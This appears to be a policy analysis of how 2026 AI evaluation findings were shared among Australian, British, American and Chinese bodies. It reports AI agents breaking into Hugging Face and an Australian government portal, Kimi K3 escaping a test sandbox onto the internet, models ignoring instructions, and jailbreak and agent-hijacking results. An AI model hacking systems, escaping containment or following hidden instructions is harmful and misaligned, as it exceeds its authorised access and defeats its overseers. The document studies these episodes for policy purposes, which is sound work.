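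Events moved faster after OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in mid-July. The intrusion went undetected for about a week, according to *Australia says OpenAI agent hacked into government website in apparent first*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. OpenAI disclosed a security incident on 21 July, and the timing suggests it was this one. If so, the public heard within about a week of the break-in, and Hugging Face presumably heard no later. By 12 August, then, the company had already been through one public scandal over an agent break-in and knew how seriously people would take another. By late September, independent investigators had released a timeline of the attack. The US Senate was also investigating, and Senator Josh Hawley had given Altman until 1 October to answer questions, according to TechSpot.

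### What Australia has done since

Albanese ordered a rapid review when he announced the breach. His department ran it with five other government bodies, including Services Australia, which had missed the break-in, and the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations but did not release the findings, so outsiders can't tell how much blame the review placed on Services Australia.

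The government also announced that it would create an AI safety regulator. Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*, reported that AI companies would have to report hacks. Under the published recommendations, however, the government would only "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the recommendations create no duty and set no start date. The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027, so as of early December a company in OpenAI's position could still largely choose when to tell Australia.

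The obligations under consideration include rapid notification of incidents and a requirement to let independent evaluators test models. The testing requirement could matter as much as notification for findings that cross borders. If it became law, an Australian evaluator might be able to insist on testing an American model, which neither AISI nor CAISI can do. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the October inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting. Supporting it is easier while the deadlines and penalties are still unwritten, but their statements should make outright opposition more awkward later. Anthropic added that it had checked whether its own models had gained unauthorised access to Australian government systems and found no cases.

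Two of the recommendations may work against each other. One is for legal protections for companies that report incidents or near misses, like the existing "Limited Use" rules, which restrict how Australian agencies can use what a company tells them about a cyber incident. The other is for officials to consider criminal penalties for the worst regulatory breaches and a new "failure to prevent" offence for developers that don't take reasonable steps to stop a model from doing harm. The AI researcher Toby Walsh argued for criminal liability because these companies are too rich for fines to hurt. He may be right about fines, but if the developer is the only one who knows about a break-in, the threat of prosecution gives it a reason to keep quiet. The government could try to protect the report and still punish the carelessness that led to the incident, but that report would often be the main evidence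 of carelessness.

A reporting deadline would also shorten only part of the delay. If the law had given OpenAI three days from 12 August, Australia would have heard 26 days sooner, but still 57 days after the break-in. To shorten the rest, developers would have to notice what their agents are doing in real time. Ax Sharma, head of research at the security firm Manifold Security, said that if a laboratory as well resourced as OpenAI could not do this, other organisations should assume they couldn't either without dedicated monitoring (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*).

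## Sharing among allied institutes, and the American request to test first

AISI discovered how Mythos 5 would behave because Anthropic chose to let it test the model. In September 2026 the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them, and AISI had no power to insist on earlier access. An evaluator can only report on models it can access, so a government that controls access also has a lot of control over which country learns of a danger first.

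### How Britain and the United States came to test together

The arrangement began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, where leading developers made a non-binding agreement to let governments test their models before release. In 2024 a committee of MPs found that the new British institute had been unable to access some developers' models, as Rowe reported in *MPs on AI*. The committee wanted the next government to identify any developer that had refused access.

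In April 2024 the British and American governments signed a memorandum under which their institutes would develop tests together, exchange staff and jointly test at least one publicly available model. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give CAISI's predecessor access to major new models before and after release. The American institute planned to work with AISI when giving the companies feedback.

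The first model the two institutes tested together before release was an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in October 2024. Each ran its own tests of the model's biology knowledge, hacking, programming and safeguards. In a joint report four weeks after the release, they wrote that they could routinely get past the safeguards with jailbreaks, which are prompts or tricks that make a model ignore its restrictions. That December they tested OpenAI's o1 in the same way, and they have also jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Two sets of tests cost more than one, but a developer can't easily dismiss a result as a quirk of the test if a second institute gets the same result. AISI had no second institute's result to support its own in July, when it was investigating its own accident.

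The companies also benefited from these arrangements. In September 2025 OpenAI described how CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. An attacker who combined them with a trick for hijacking the model could take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report. The process was much like ordinary coordinated disclosure, probably because the flaws were largely in conventional software that engineers could patch. AISI also sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse.

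By the summer of 2026 the voluntary system seemed to be working. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament on 8 July that AISI was already receiving recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). He defended the arrangement but would not rule out legislation.

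### What the wider network shares

Cooperation is looser outside that partnership. Ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with AISI as its coordinator.

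The network's first three joint exercises were mainly about how to test models. For the launch, several members ran the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, covering general knowledge, invented answers and performance in different languages. In early 2025 they tested how safely two models behaved in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi. By the middle of that year they were testing agents for fraud, hacking and leaks of sensitive information.

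Practice of this kind is useful because small differences in settings can change a model's score, and an institute that receives a worrying result from abroad will want to repeat it. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that several national institutes, including the American one, use AISI's free testing software, Inspect. So an institute could in principle send the task and settings to another institute, which could run the same test the same day.

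The colleague would still need access to the model. The first two exercises used open-weight models, so nobody had to ask a developer for permission. For access to an unreleased model, each institute depends on its own agreement with the developer, and belonging to the network gives it no right to a model that another member has. The network's mission statement allowed members to share results from their own evaluations where appropriate, but did not require them to warn each other about a danger. The United States is the only member known to have heard from AISI in July. So Canada or Kenya would hear about a dangerous American model only if the evaluator chose to tell them and its agreement with the developer allowed it.

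### A jailbreak that stopped a model worldwide

American restrictions began before AISI's July tests. On 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export-control directive concerning Anthropic's new model, Fable 5. Export controls limit the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, and under American rules sharing it with a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. The directive came from the Commerce Department and led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*.

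*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the US government had barred Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. AI companies seldom know their customers' citizenship, which may be why Anthropic withdrew the models completely instead of blocking only foreigners. *Check Before Launch*, from the American think tank Third Way, describes the effect on Fable 5 as a worldwide suspension.

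The directive came after another company found a way around Fable's safeguards and alerted administration officials, who had taken no part in earlier safety evaluations of the model. Third Way argues that nobody had systematically evaluated Fable or established that it was more dangerous than other models. This is a serious criticism because jailbreaks are common, and few models would stay on the market if one jailbreak were enough to stop them.

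The finding reached the home government and had a drastic result, but a foreign evaluator might reasonably worry about reporting the same way. A report to Washington could get a model withdrawn while hospitals and security teams in the evaluator's own country were using it, over a fault the developer might have reduced with better filters. If the company that found the jailbreak competes with Anthropic, it had a commercial reason to go to the government. An official who receives such a report needs someone to check how serious it is, and CAISI was supposed to do that. Third Way puts CAISI's budget at $15 million, somewhat more than ABC News did, and says even that is too little for systematic testing.

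President Trump's executive order that month had asked for voluntary review before release, but officials had not yet built the process, so they improvised. On 25 June Axios reported that two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios called it the first time the American government had asked a company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer" and that the company would prefer a different arrangement in the long term, according to a memo quoted by Gold in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*.

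Gold also reported that companies were confused about who was in charge, because the order to Anthropic had come from the Commerce Department and the request to OpenAI from the White House. Brad Carson, head of a political group that campaigns for AI safety, accepted that the government could recall a dangerous model but called its approach "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless". By mid-July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). If American developers couldn't tell which agency was responsible, a foreign institute with an urgent finding would also have struggled to know which one to contact.

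The restrictions did not block AISI's access for long. It was testing both Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol by 25 July, six weeks after the directive.

### American tests first

In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model, Mythos 5.1, from AISI. Mythos 5.1 was the successor to the model that had attacked the open-source project. Anthropic's announcement said it was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was working with the American government to extend access to others, including foreign partners, as quickly as possible.

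Ed Davey, the leader of the Liberal Democrats, raised the report in the House of Commons. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, agreed that AI posed risks to national security but said it could also help to keep people safer. The Cabinet Office said that AISI was still working with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before, ahead of its public release, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

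Politico gave a fuller explanation on 24 September, reporting that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. Burnham had met Trump at the United Nations on 22 September. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the same day, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

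A senior American official gave Politico two reasons for the request. The first was that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models, which Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) also reported. The second was that "they're American companies". The official added that this had been American policy for every new frontier model.

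The security reason has some merit. The first users of a model that is very good at finding software flaws have a chance to repair their own systems before attackers get a similar tool. Each extra organisation with access also makes a leak or an accident more likely, and AISI had just had an accident. The official doesn't seem to have used that argument, though it was probably the best one available. But AISI is a small group of government specialists who look for dangers, so delaying their access to a model protects American networks much less than delaying its sale to the public would.

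It is also hard to tell how strict the policy was. Only a few weeks earlier, AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. American officials may have tested it first and still left time for AISI. If so, the policy set the order of testing and Britain lost little. But American organisations were already using Mythos 5.1 while AISI had no access to it.

That second situation worried the British for good reason. British hospitals and banks use much of the same software as American ones, so they would need to know about any new hacking skill at about the same time, but they would have had to rely on the Americans to tell them. CAISI has much less money than AISI, so the policy gave the weaker evaluator first access and left AISI unable to check its results. Even if CAISI passed on everything it found, AISI might have noticed something that CAISI had missed.

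### The reversal, and the position in December

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its request, allowing American developers to give AISI early access again. Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026) relayed that the decision followed private lobbying by Narayan and also covered Google DeepMind. Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions from Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

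Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI got its access back after 17 days. That is the time between the two newspaper reports. AISI was probably without access for longer, because Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 before Politico revealed the request. AISI had access again by 23 October, when it published replays and simulated tests that included Mythos 5.1. Butcher also attributes Anthropic's decision to withhold the model to the White House.

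No new restriction had become public by early December, but the White House could make the same request about the next model. The reversal allowed companies to share their models but did not require them to, and no published agreement sets out how long American officials may keep a model to themselves or what they must tell Britain in the meantime.

### MPs and AISI respond

Two days after the Telegraph's report, the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee began hearing evidence on AI safety. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explained why they had left over safety concerns, and MPs then questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind about how they worked with AISI. AISI appeared on the last panel, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

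The first report came out on 18 November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, with recommendations for each. The second is the lack of any statutory power to obtain models. Others include having no mandatory incident reporting and no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment.

The committee argued that voluntary cooperation can't guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when a company and a public body disagree about a model's safety. AISI and Anthropic had such a disagreement in October about the newer Claude models, and a right to test them would not have settled it. To settle such disputes, Britain would need something like the power to halt deployment, or at least a rule about who bears the burden of proof.

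The committee said the American and Chinese companies behind most leading models are outside Britain's jurisdiction. Its report therefore deals mainly with what Britain can do at home, and the MPs published a separate call for evidence on a global convention on AI safety and security. They want Britain to pursue the convention in 2027, when it chairs the G20 group of large economies. A convention could commit other governments to give allied evaluators access, which a British statute can't do. It would need the agreement of the American government, which had just restricted AISI's access, and probably of China.

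On 29 November AISI's directors wrote directly to Burnham. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) warned that companies were now using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They were highly uncertain how far it would go, including whether AI might eventually build more capable AI without human involvement. They believed, again with great uncertainty, that on the current course AI's abilities could advance "faster than the ability to oversee and control them", with potentially significant harm.

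Burnham read these passages to a committee of senior MPs the next day, and the government published the four-page letter that afternoon. Liam Byrne, the MP who chairs the business committee, published a transcript of the exchange (Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The evaluator's warning therefore reached its own prime minister and then the public in about a day. This was possible partly because the warning concerned a general trend. If the directors had written about a fault in one unreleased American model, publication could have broken their agreement with its developer and helped attackers.

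The letter was also cautious, and it does not prove that AI is about to escape control. But its subject makes early access more important. If companies use new models internally to build the next ones, some of the danger arises before public release, when AISI can see only what the companies choose to show it.

Burnham announced four principles for an international agreement, to be called the Manchester Compact: people should keep control of AI; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI should serve the public good. Burnham suggested that the experts might work inside the laboratories. According to *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), AISI was to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and offer its expertise to other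 countries.

Byrne doubted that the companies would cooperate, and complained that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that the principles came partly from conversations with the companies, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry wanted governments to intervene. That is encouraging, but people who want governments to intervene might still not let a particular government read everything. For now Burnham was asking the companies to be transparent, and no law could make them share a model.

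### Would a law help?

Britain has considered such a law before. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* describes an earlier plan to make companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding. Two years after the first complaints about access, Britain still had no legislation on frontier AI safety. In a letter to Byrne on 23 September, the day before Politico's report, Narayan (2026) said only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go.

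The simplest law would let AISI test any model before a company could offer it in Britain, wherever the company was based. Such a law might well have helped in September, because the White House had only made a request. Anthropic could have cited a legal duty to allow the tests, which is a much stronger reply than saying it would like to help.

A British statute would have done little in June. The export-control directive was an order, so Anthropic would have had to choose which country's law to break. It would almost certainly have obeyed the American one, since most of its staff and business are in the United States. A law tied to British sales would also not have covered Mythos 5.1 while Anthropic offered it only to American organisations. Nor would it cover models that a company uses only internally, such as the OpenAI agent that broke into the Australian Medicare portal. Parliament could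 write a broader law, but it would be harder to enforce against a company whose computers are abroad.

The usual argument against compulsion is that AISI gets more from friendly companies than a law could easily demand. For example, these companies remove a model's safeguards for AISI and let their engineers answer its questions. A company that resented a new law could hand over a model on the last permitted day and explain nothing. It could also delay launching its products in Britain. Apple and Meta both held back some AI products from the European Union in 2024 and blamed its regulations.

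These drawbacks are real, but the events of September weaken the argument. Anthropic doesn't appear to have fallen out with AISI. It wrote that it wanted to widen access quickly, but withheld the model because Washington had asked it to. More goodwill from Anthropic would not have fixed that. A legal duty might suit the companies, since it would give them a reason to refuse such requests. OpenAI and Anthropic had welcomed mandatory reporting in Australia, although they may feel differently about compulsory testing.

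The goodwill most at risk is probably the American government's. Butcher describes the two governments as divided over how tightly to regulate AI, with Trump arguing that American developers should largely police themselves. Narayan got AISI's access back by lobbying, and a British law aimed mainly at American companies would make future lobbying harder. An agreement on timing might achieve more than such a law. The United States could test first for a fixed number of days, then let AISI test before anybody outside the government used the model. The Americans would get their head start, and Britain could still look for dangers itself. Britain could combine the agreement with a narrow law for models on sale to the British public, where its legal position is strongest.

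Cavanaugh and Camilleri would like AISI to depend less on early access. They suggest it should help build Britain's private testing industry and use its independence from both AI superpowers to act as an honest broker in research. AISI could do both regardless of what Washington decided, but British ministers would then have to learn about dangers in unreleased American models mainly from the Americans.

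## American and British tests of Chinese models

American and British evaluators seldom need permission to test a Chinese model. The leading Chinese developers usually publish their models' weights (the trained parameters), so an evaluator can download a model and run it on its own computers. AISI could not have done that with Mythos 5.1. But an evaluator that doesn't need the developer's help also has less reason to talk to it. CAISI announced five tests of Chinese models between September 2025 and July 2026, the last of them jointly with AISI. None of the announcements mentions telling the developer or the Chinese government before publication. That doesn't prove nobody got in touch, but it is very different from how CAISI worked with OpenAI on the ChatGPT Agent flaws.

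### DeepSeek

On 30 September 2025, CAISI published its evaluation of three models from DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed it to test leading Chinese models and publish the results. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that CAISI compared R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with three OpenAI models and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks).

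The most worrying result concerned agent hijacking, in which somebody hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email, and the agent follows them instead of its user's. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow hidden instructions than the American frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away their users' login details. R1-0528 also complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models.

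Hijacking hurts businesses that use the model honestly. They can reduce the risk by giving their agents less access to passwords and outside messages, so they benefit from a warning even if DeepSeek changes nothing. The jailbreak result was mainly useful to DeepSeek, which could use it to train its next model better. Publishing it gave criminals little help because the technique was already common.

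CAISI ran its own copies of the weights rather than using DeepSeek's service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The results therefore apply to companies that host the model themselves. DeepSeek's service may do better because it adds filters. Two weeks earlier, in a *Nature* paper about R1, DeepSeek had acknowledged that people could jailbreak the model and reported that its filtering made the service safer. So the company already knew about the weakness, although CAISI's figures were new.

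The timing is harder to defend. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, more than eight months before the report. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, written by someone who led AI diplomacy at the US State Department, claims first-hand knowledge that CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release. It says the results then "languish[ed] internally for months" because the leaders of the Commerce Department could not decide what to do with them.

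This is one person's recollection, and the author wants the government to test and restrict Chinese models more aggressively. But the account is plausible, and it embarrasses the author's own side. R1 came out on the day Trump took office, and the new administration did not turn the old safety institute into CAISI until June. If the account is right, the US government knew something about R1 for most of the year that companies using the model did not. Over roughly the same period, downloads of DeepSeek's models on model-sharing platforms rose by nearly 1,000%, by CAISI's count. There was no fix to wait for and no sign of negotiations with DeepSeek, so the usual reasons for delaying disclosure did not apply.

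### From Kimi K2 Thinking to GLM-5.2

CAISI was quicker with Kimi K2 Thinking, publishing its results 36 days after Moonshot AI of Beijing released the model on 6 November 2025. It judged the model the most capable from China so far, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 51% on CVE-Bench, a hacking benchmark, against 37% for V3.1 and 66% for GPT-5. It did no better than V3.1 on Cybench, another hacking benchmark. In its other main finding, on censorship, CAISI reported that the model agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese, and 7% in English. The announcement gave no jailbreak or hijacking results, so it contained no safety flaw for Moonshot to fix.

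CAISI's (2026) evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May, was also mostly about capability and cost. The model solved an estimated 32% of a set of hard hacking puzzles, compared with 71% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. CAISI put it about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own figures suggested about two. Both estimates could be accurate, because a developer can report the benchmarks on which its model does best. CAISI had committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, which counts in its favour, but some of them were private, so DeepSeek couldn't check those results.

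CAISI looked at safety in much more detail when it tested GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, had released on 16 June 2026. CAISI's 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains how CAISI ran the model on its own servers with the settings Z.ai recommended. It first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up properly. This was a sensible precaution, because developers who dispute a result usually begin with the set-up.

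None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2. It also held out longer than other open-weight models against attacks that an automated system kept improving, though not as long as closed American models. It refused most of 30 openly malicious questions about hacking, even with a jailbreak. But it refused none of the ten practical tasks from CAISI that involved writing an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). An attacker could apparently avoid the safeguards just by not stating bad intentions. GLM-5.2 also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

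The report presents some of Z.ai's claims alongside CAISI's results and notes that Z.ai had published no figures on hacking, hijacking or safeguards. It includes no comment from the company. CAISI finished the assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July, which left enough time to ask Z.ai for a reply, but there is no indication that anyone did.

AISI's separate tests of GLM-5.2 suggest that open models are catching up with closed ones. AISI found that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

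### Kimi K3, tested before its weights came out

Moonshot released its next major model, Kimi K3, as an online service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of the model on 23 July. This was a rare case of Western evaluators publishing their conclusions about a Chinese model while its developer could still decide not to release the weights.

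*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. The first, ExploitBench, has 41 tasks based on real flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites. In each task, the model has to turn a known flaw into the most powerful attack it can. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76%, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious result the test measures, whereas the American models did so on an average of 20 tasks. CAISI's report a week earlier had given GLM-5.2 a score of 21%, so small differences on this benchmark mean little.

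The second test used The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, but with so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The network had no defenders, and setting off alarms did not count against the model. The evaluators concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if somebody gave it a way in and told it to.

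Shen presented the result as a challenge to Washington's growing anxiety about Chinese models, while TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* led with the one successful run. The comparison with American models matters to a government interested in the AI race, but a hospital with a neglected network should care much more about the successful run, because a model that is weaker than its American rivals can still break into poorly defended systems.

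Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The evaluators therefore had a specific problem to report while Moonshot still controlled the weights. The assessment doesn't record whether they reported it. Moonshot later released the weights, and there is no evidence that it changed the model in response.

Moonshot may have known about the tests anyway. The evaluators could not have downloaded the weights, so they presumably used a hosted version, and they wrote that the hosting arrangements had limited which tests they could run. If Moonshot was the host, its staff could have noticed someone spending hours asking the model to attack a company network.

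### Why the weights set the deadline

Before a developer publishes a model's weights, it can respond to a warning by training the model further, removing some of its hacking skill or cancelling the release. Afterwards, it can change only its own service and its next model. A warning meant to change the model must therefore arrive before publication. The developer sets that date and an evaluator can't move it, whereas the person who finds a software flaw sets the 90-day deadline and can extend it.

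| Model | Results published | Time since release | Were the weights already public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 and V3.1 | 30 September 2025 | 253 days for R1, about 40 for V3.1 | Yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 12 December 2025 | 36 days | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 May 2026 | CAISI tested it in April | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | 17 July 2026 | 31 days | Yes |
| Kimi K3 | 23 July 2026 | 7 days | No, due four days later |
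| GLM-5.3 | 17 September 2026 | 34 days | Yes, for about 20 days |

Even with Kimi K3, four days was not enough time to retrain a large model and check the result. Moonshot could realistically have done little except delay releasing the weights. When a developer publishes the weights on release day, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.2, an outside evaluator needs early access to the model to warn the developer in time.

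Warning the developer before release matters more for some findings than for others. CAISI points out that people who host an open model can get around its safeguards even if those safeguards resist jailbreaks well, so patching one jailbreak before release would not have protected anybody for long. An early warning that the model is too good at hacking would be more useful, because the developer could decide not to release the weights. A warning about hijacking stays useful after release, because the people who need it are honest users who can add their own protections.

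FAR.AI, an American non-profit that tests models, has a rule of telling developers about flaws they can patch and the wider community about those they can't (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026, *Security Stress Test*). The rule seems right, but some flaws fit both categories. DeepSeek can block a jailbreak on its own service within hours, while every downloaded copy stays vulnerable. Waiting 90 days to publish wouldn't protect anyone who had downloaded the model, so a finder could reasonably give DeepSeek a few days to protect its service and then publish a warning that leaves out the method.

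### Z.ai delays GLM-5.3

Three weeks after Moonshot's deadline, Z.ai left more time for such warnings. On 14 August it said that its new model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In the meantime, security partners vetted by Z.ai tested the model, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports, and Z.ai published the model's scores on two hacking benchmarks, including ExploitBench. A month earlier, CAISI had pointed out that Z.ai had published no such scores for GLM-5.2. This criticism may have influenced Z.ai, but the company also had its own reasons to be careful with a stronger model.

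The delay does not seem to have fixed the main problem. CAISI's assessment, published on 17 September, called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks. Anthropic published its own tests on 29 September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Anthropic's Mythos, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

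Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, so it benefits when people think open models are dangerous. Other evaluators support at least part of what it found. Irregular, an AI security firm, reported in late October that GLM-5.3 had completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open model. Irregular also found that the model refused none of the offensive tasks and repeatedly reproduced code from memory after being told not to. Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment on Irregular's report.

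The next day Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own test. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report, puts the model's ability to write attack code at more than twice its predecessor's. The weights had by then been public for about two months, so the institute could still warn Japanese companies about the threat, but it was too late to influence the release.

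### A finding that may have been the tester's fault

The official tests measured what Chinese models could do when asked. In August, the American security firm Frontier Security reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had misbehaved by finding a way out of a test environment onto the internet, according to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026). The firm took this as evidence that the model lacked the safeguards of other leading models. Moonshot had already published the model's weights.

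The fullest account of the argument that followed is 衡宇's Chinese-language *Kimi K3也失控了…学霸AI逃离沙箱只为找答案* (2026). 衡宇 wrote that the model had only looked up answers on public sites such as GitHub and had attacked nobody. Frontier Security had used Inspect, AISI's free testing software, and blamed a hole in the software's default settings. AISI called the firm's claims "inaccurate and irresponsible" and said that users had to configure the software themselves. Frontier Security answered that it had not changed the defaults.

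Frontier Security, an American firm, used British software, Inspect, to test a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, but the argument was between the firm and Britain's AISI. It resembled the dispute over AISI's own July tests, in which a model had also misused an internet connection. If Frontier Security was right about Inspect's default settings, other institutes that use the software needed to know about them as urgently as Moonshot needed to know about its model. A private message to AISI might have settled the question of the settings before publication. It is unclear whether the firm sent one or contacted Moonshot.

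衡宇 treated the episode as a mild joke about a star pupil sneaking out to find the answers, and listed it alongside similar incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. So a finding about a Chinese model and AISI's objection both reached Chinese readers within a day or two, even without an official route.

### How far to trust the results

When CAISI published its DeepSeek report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, said that "American AI dominates" and that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center's mission under its new name includes assessing the systems of "adversaries", opposing burdensome foreign regulation of American technology and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. This gives Chinese engineers some reason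 to read its reports as advertising.

Lutnick's comments don't make the measurements wrong, though. CAISI has published results that did not suit that message. It found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and it credited GLM-5.2 with resisting hijacking. Anyone can also download the Chinese models and repeat the public tests, so outsiders can check CAISI's findings on them more easily than its findings on closed American models.

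A better objection is that, in its safety tests of GLM-5.2, CAISI ran the closed American models with the filters that ordinary customers get and the Chinese ones without any extra filters. CAISI reasoned that a company hosting an open model would run it that way. That is a fair answer for somebody choosing between the products. But the results are weaker evidence of how carefully each company trained its model, and a Chinese developer could reasonably complain if officials used them to accuse it of carelessness. An American open-weight model, run the same way, would be a better comparison. The DeepSeek study included one, OpenAI's gpt-oss, but NIST's announcement gives only a combined jailbreak figure for the American models.

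Joint tests with Britain make the results a little more credible. The Just Security article argues that regular joint assessments among close partners would make it harder for Beijing to dismiss the results as American protectionism. Because Britain is an American ally, these assessments would probably persuade other governments more than they would persuade Beijing. A result from Singapore or Kenya, both members of the testing network, might be more persuasive in China.

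When Australia and other countries restricted DeepSeek on government devices in February 2025, before CAISI had published anything, China's foreign ministry objected to "politicising" trade and technology. American proposals for using the tests give Beijing some grounds for suspicion. The Just Security article recommends using test results to decide which Chinese models to restrict, and also calls for "direct action to degrade China's AI developers". A company has little reason to discuss its model's weaknesses with an evaluator if it expects its answers to be used to argue for a ban.

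The law may discourage private warnings too. Z.ai is on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to organisations that the American government considers a security concern. American export rules generally do not cover published information, so a private American evaluator may find it legally simpler to publish a flaw than to send Z.ai the details. Chinese rules on reporting software flaws to the government add to the difficulty, because a warning to a Chinese company may also reach Beijing. The two governments could avoid some of these problems by passing on test results through their agreed channel for AI incidents.

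### Chinese tests of American models

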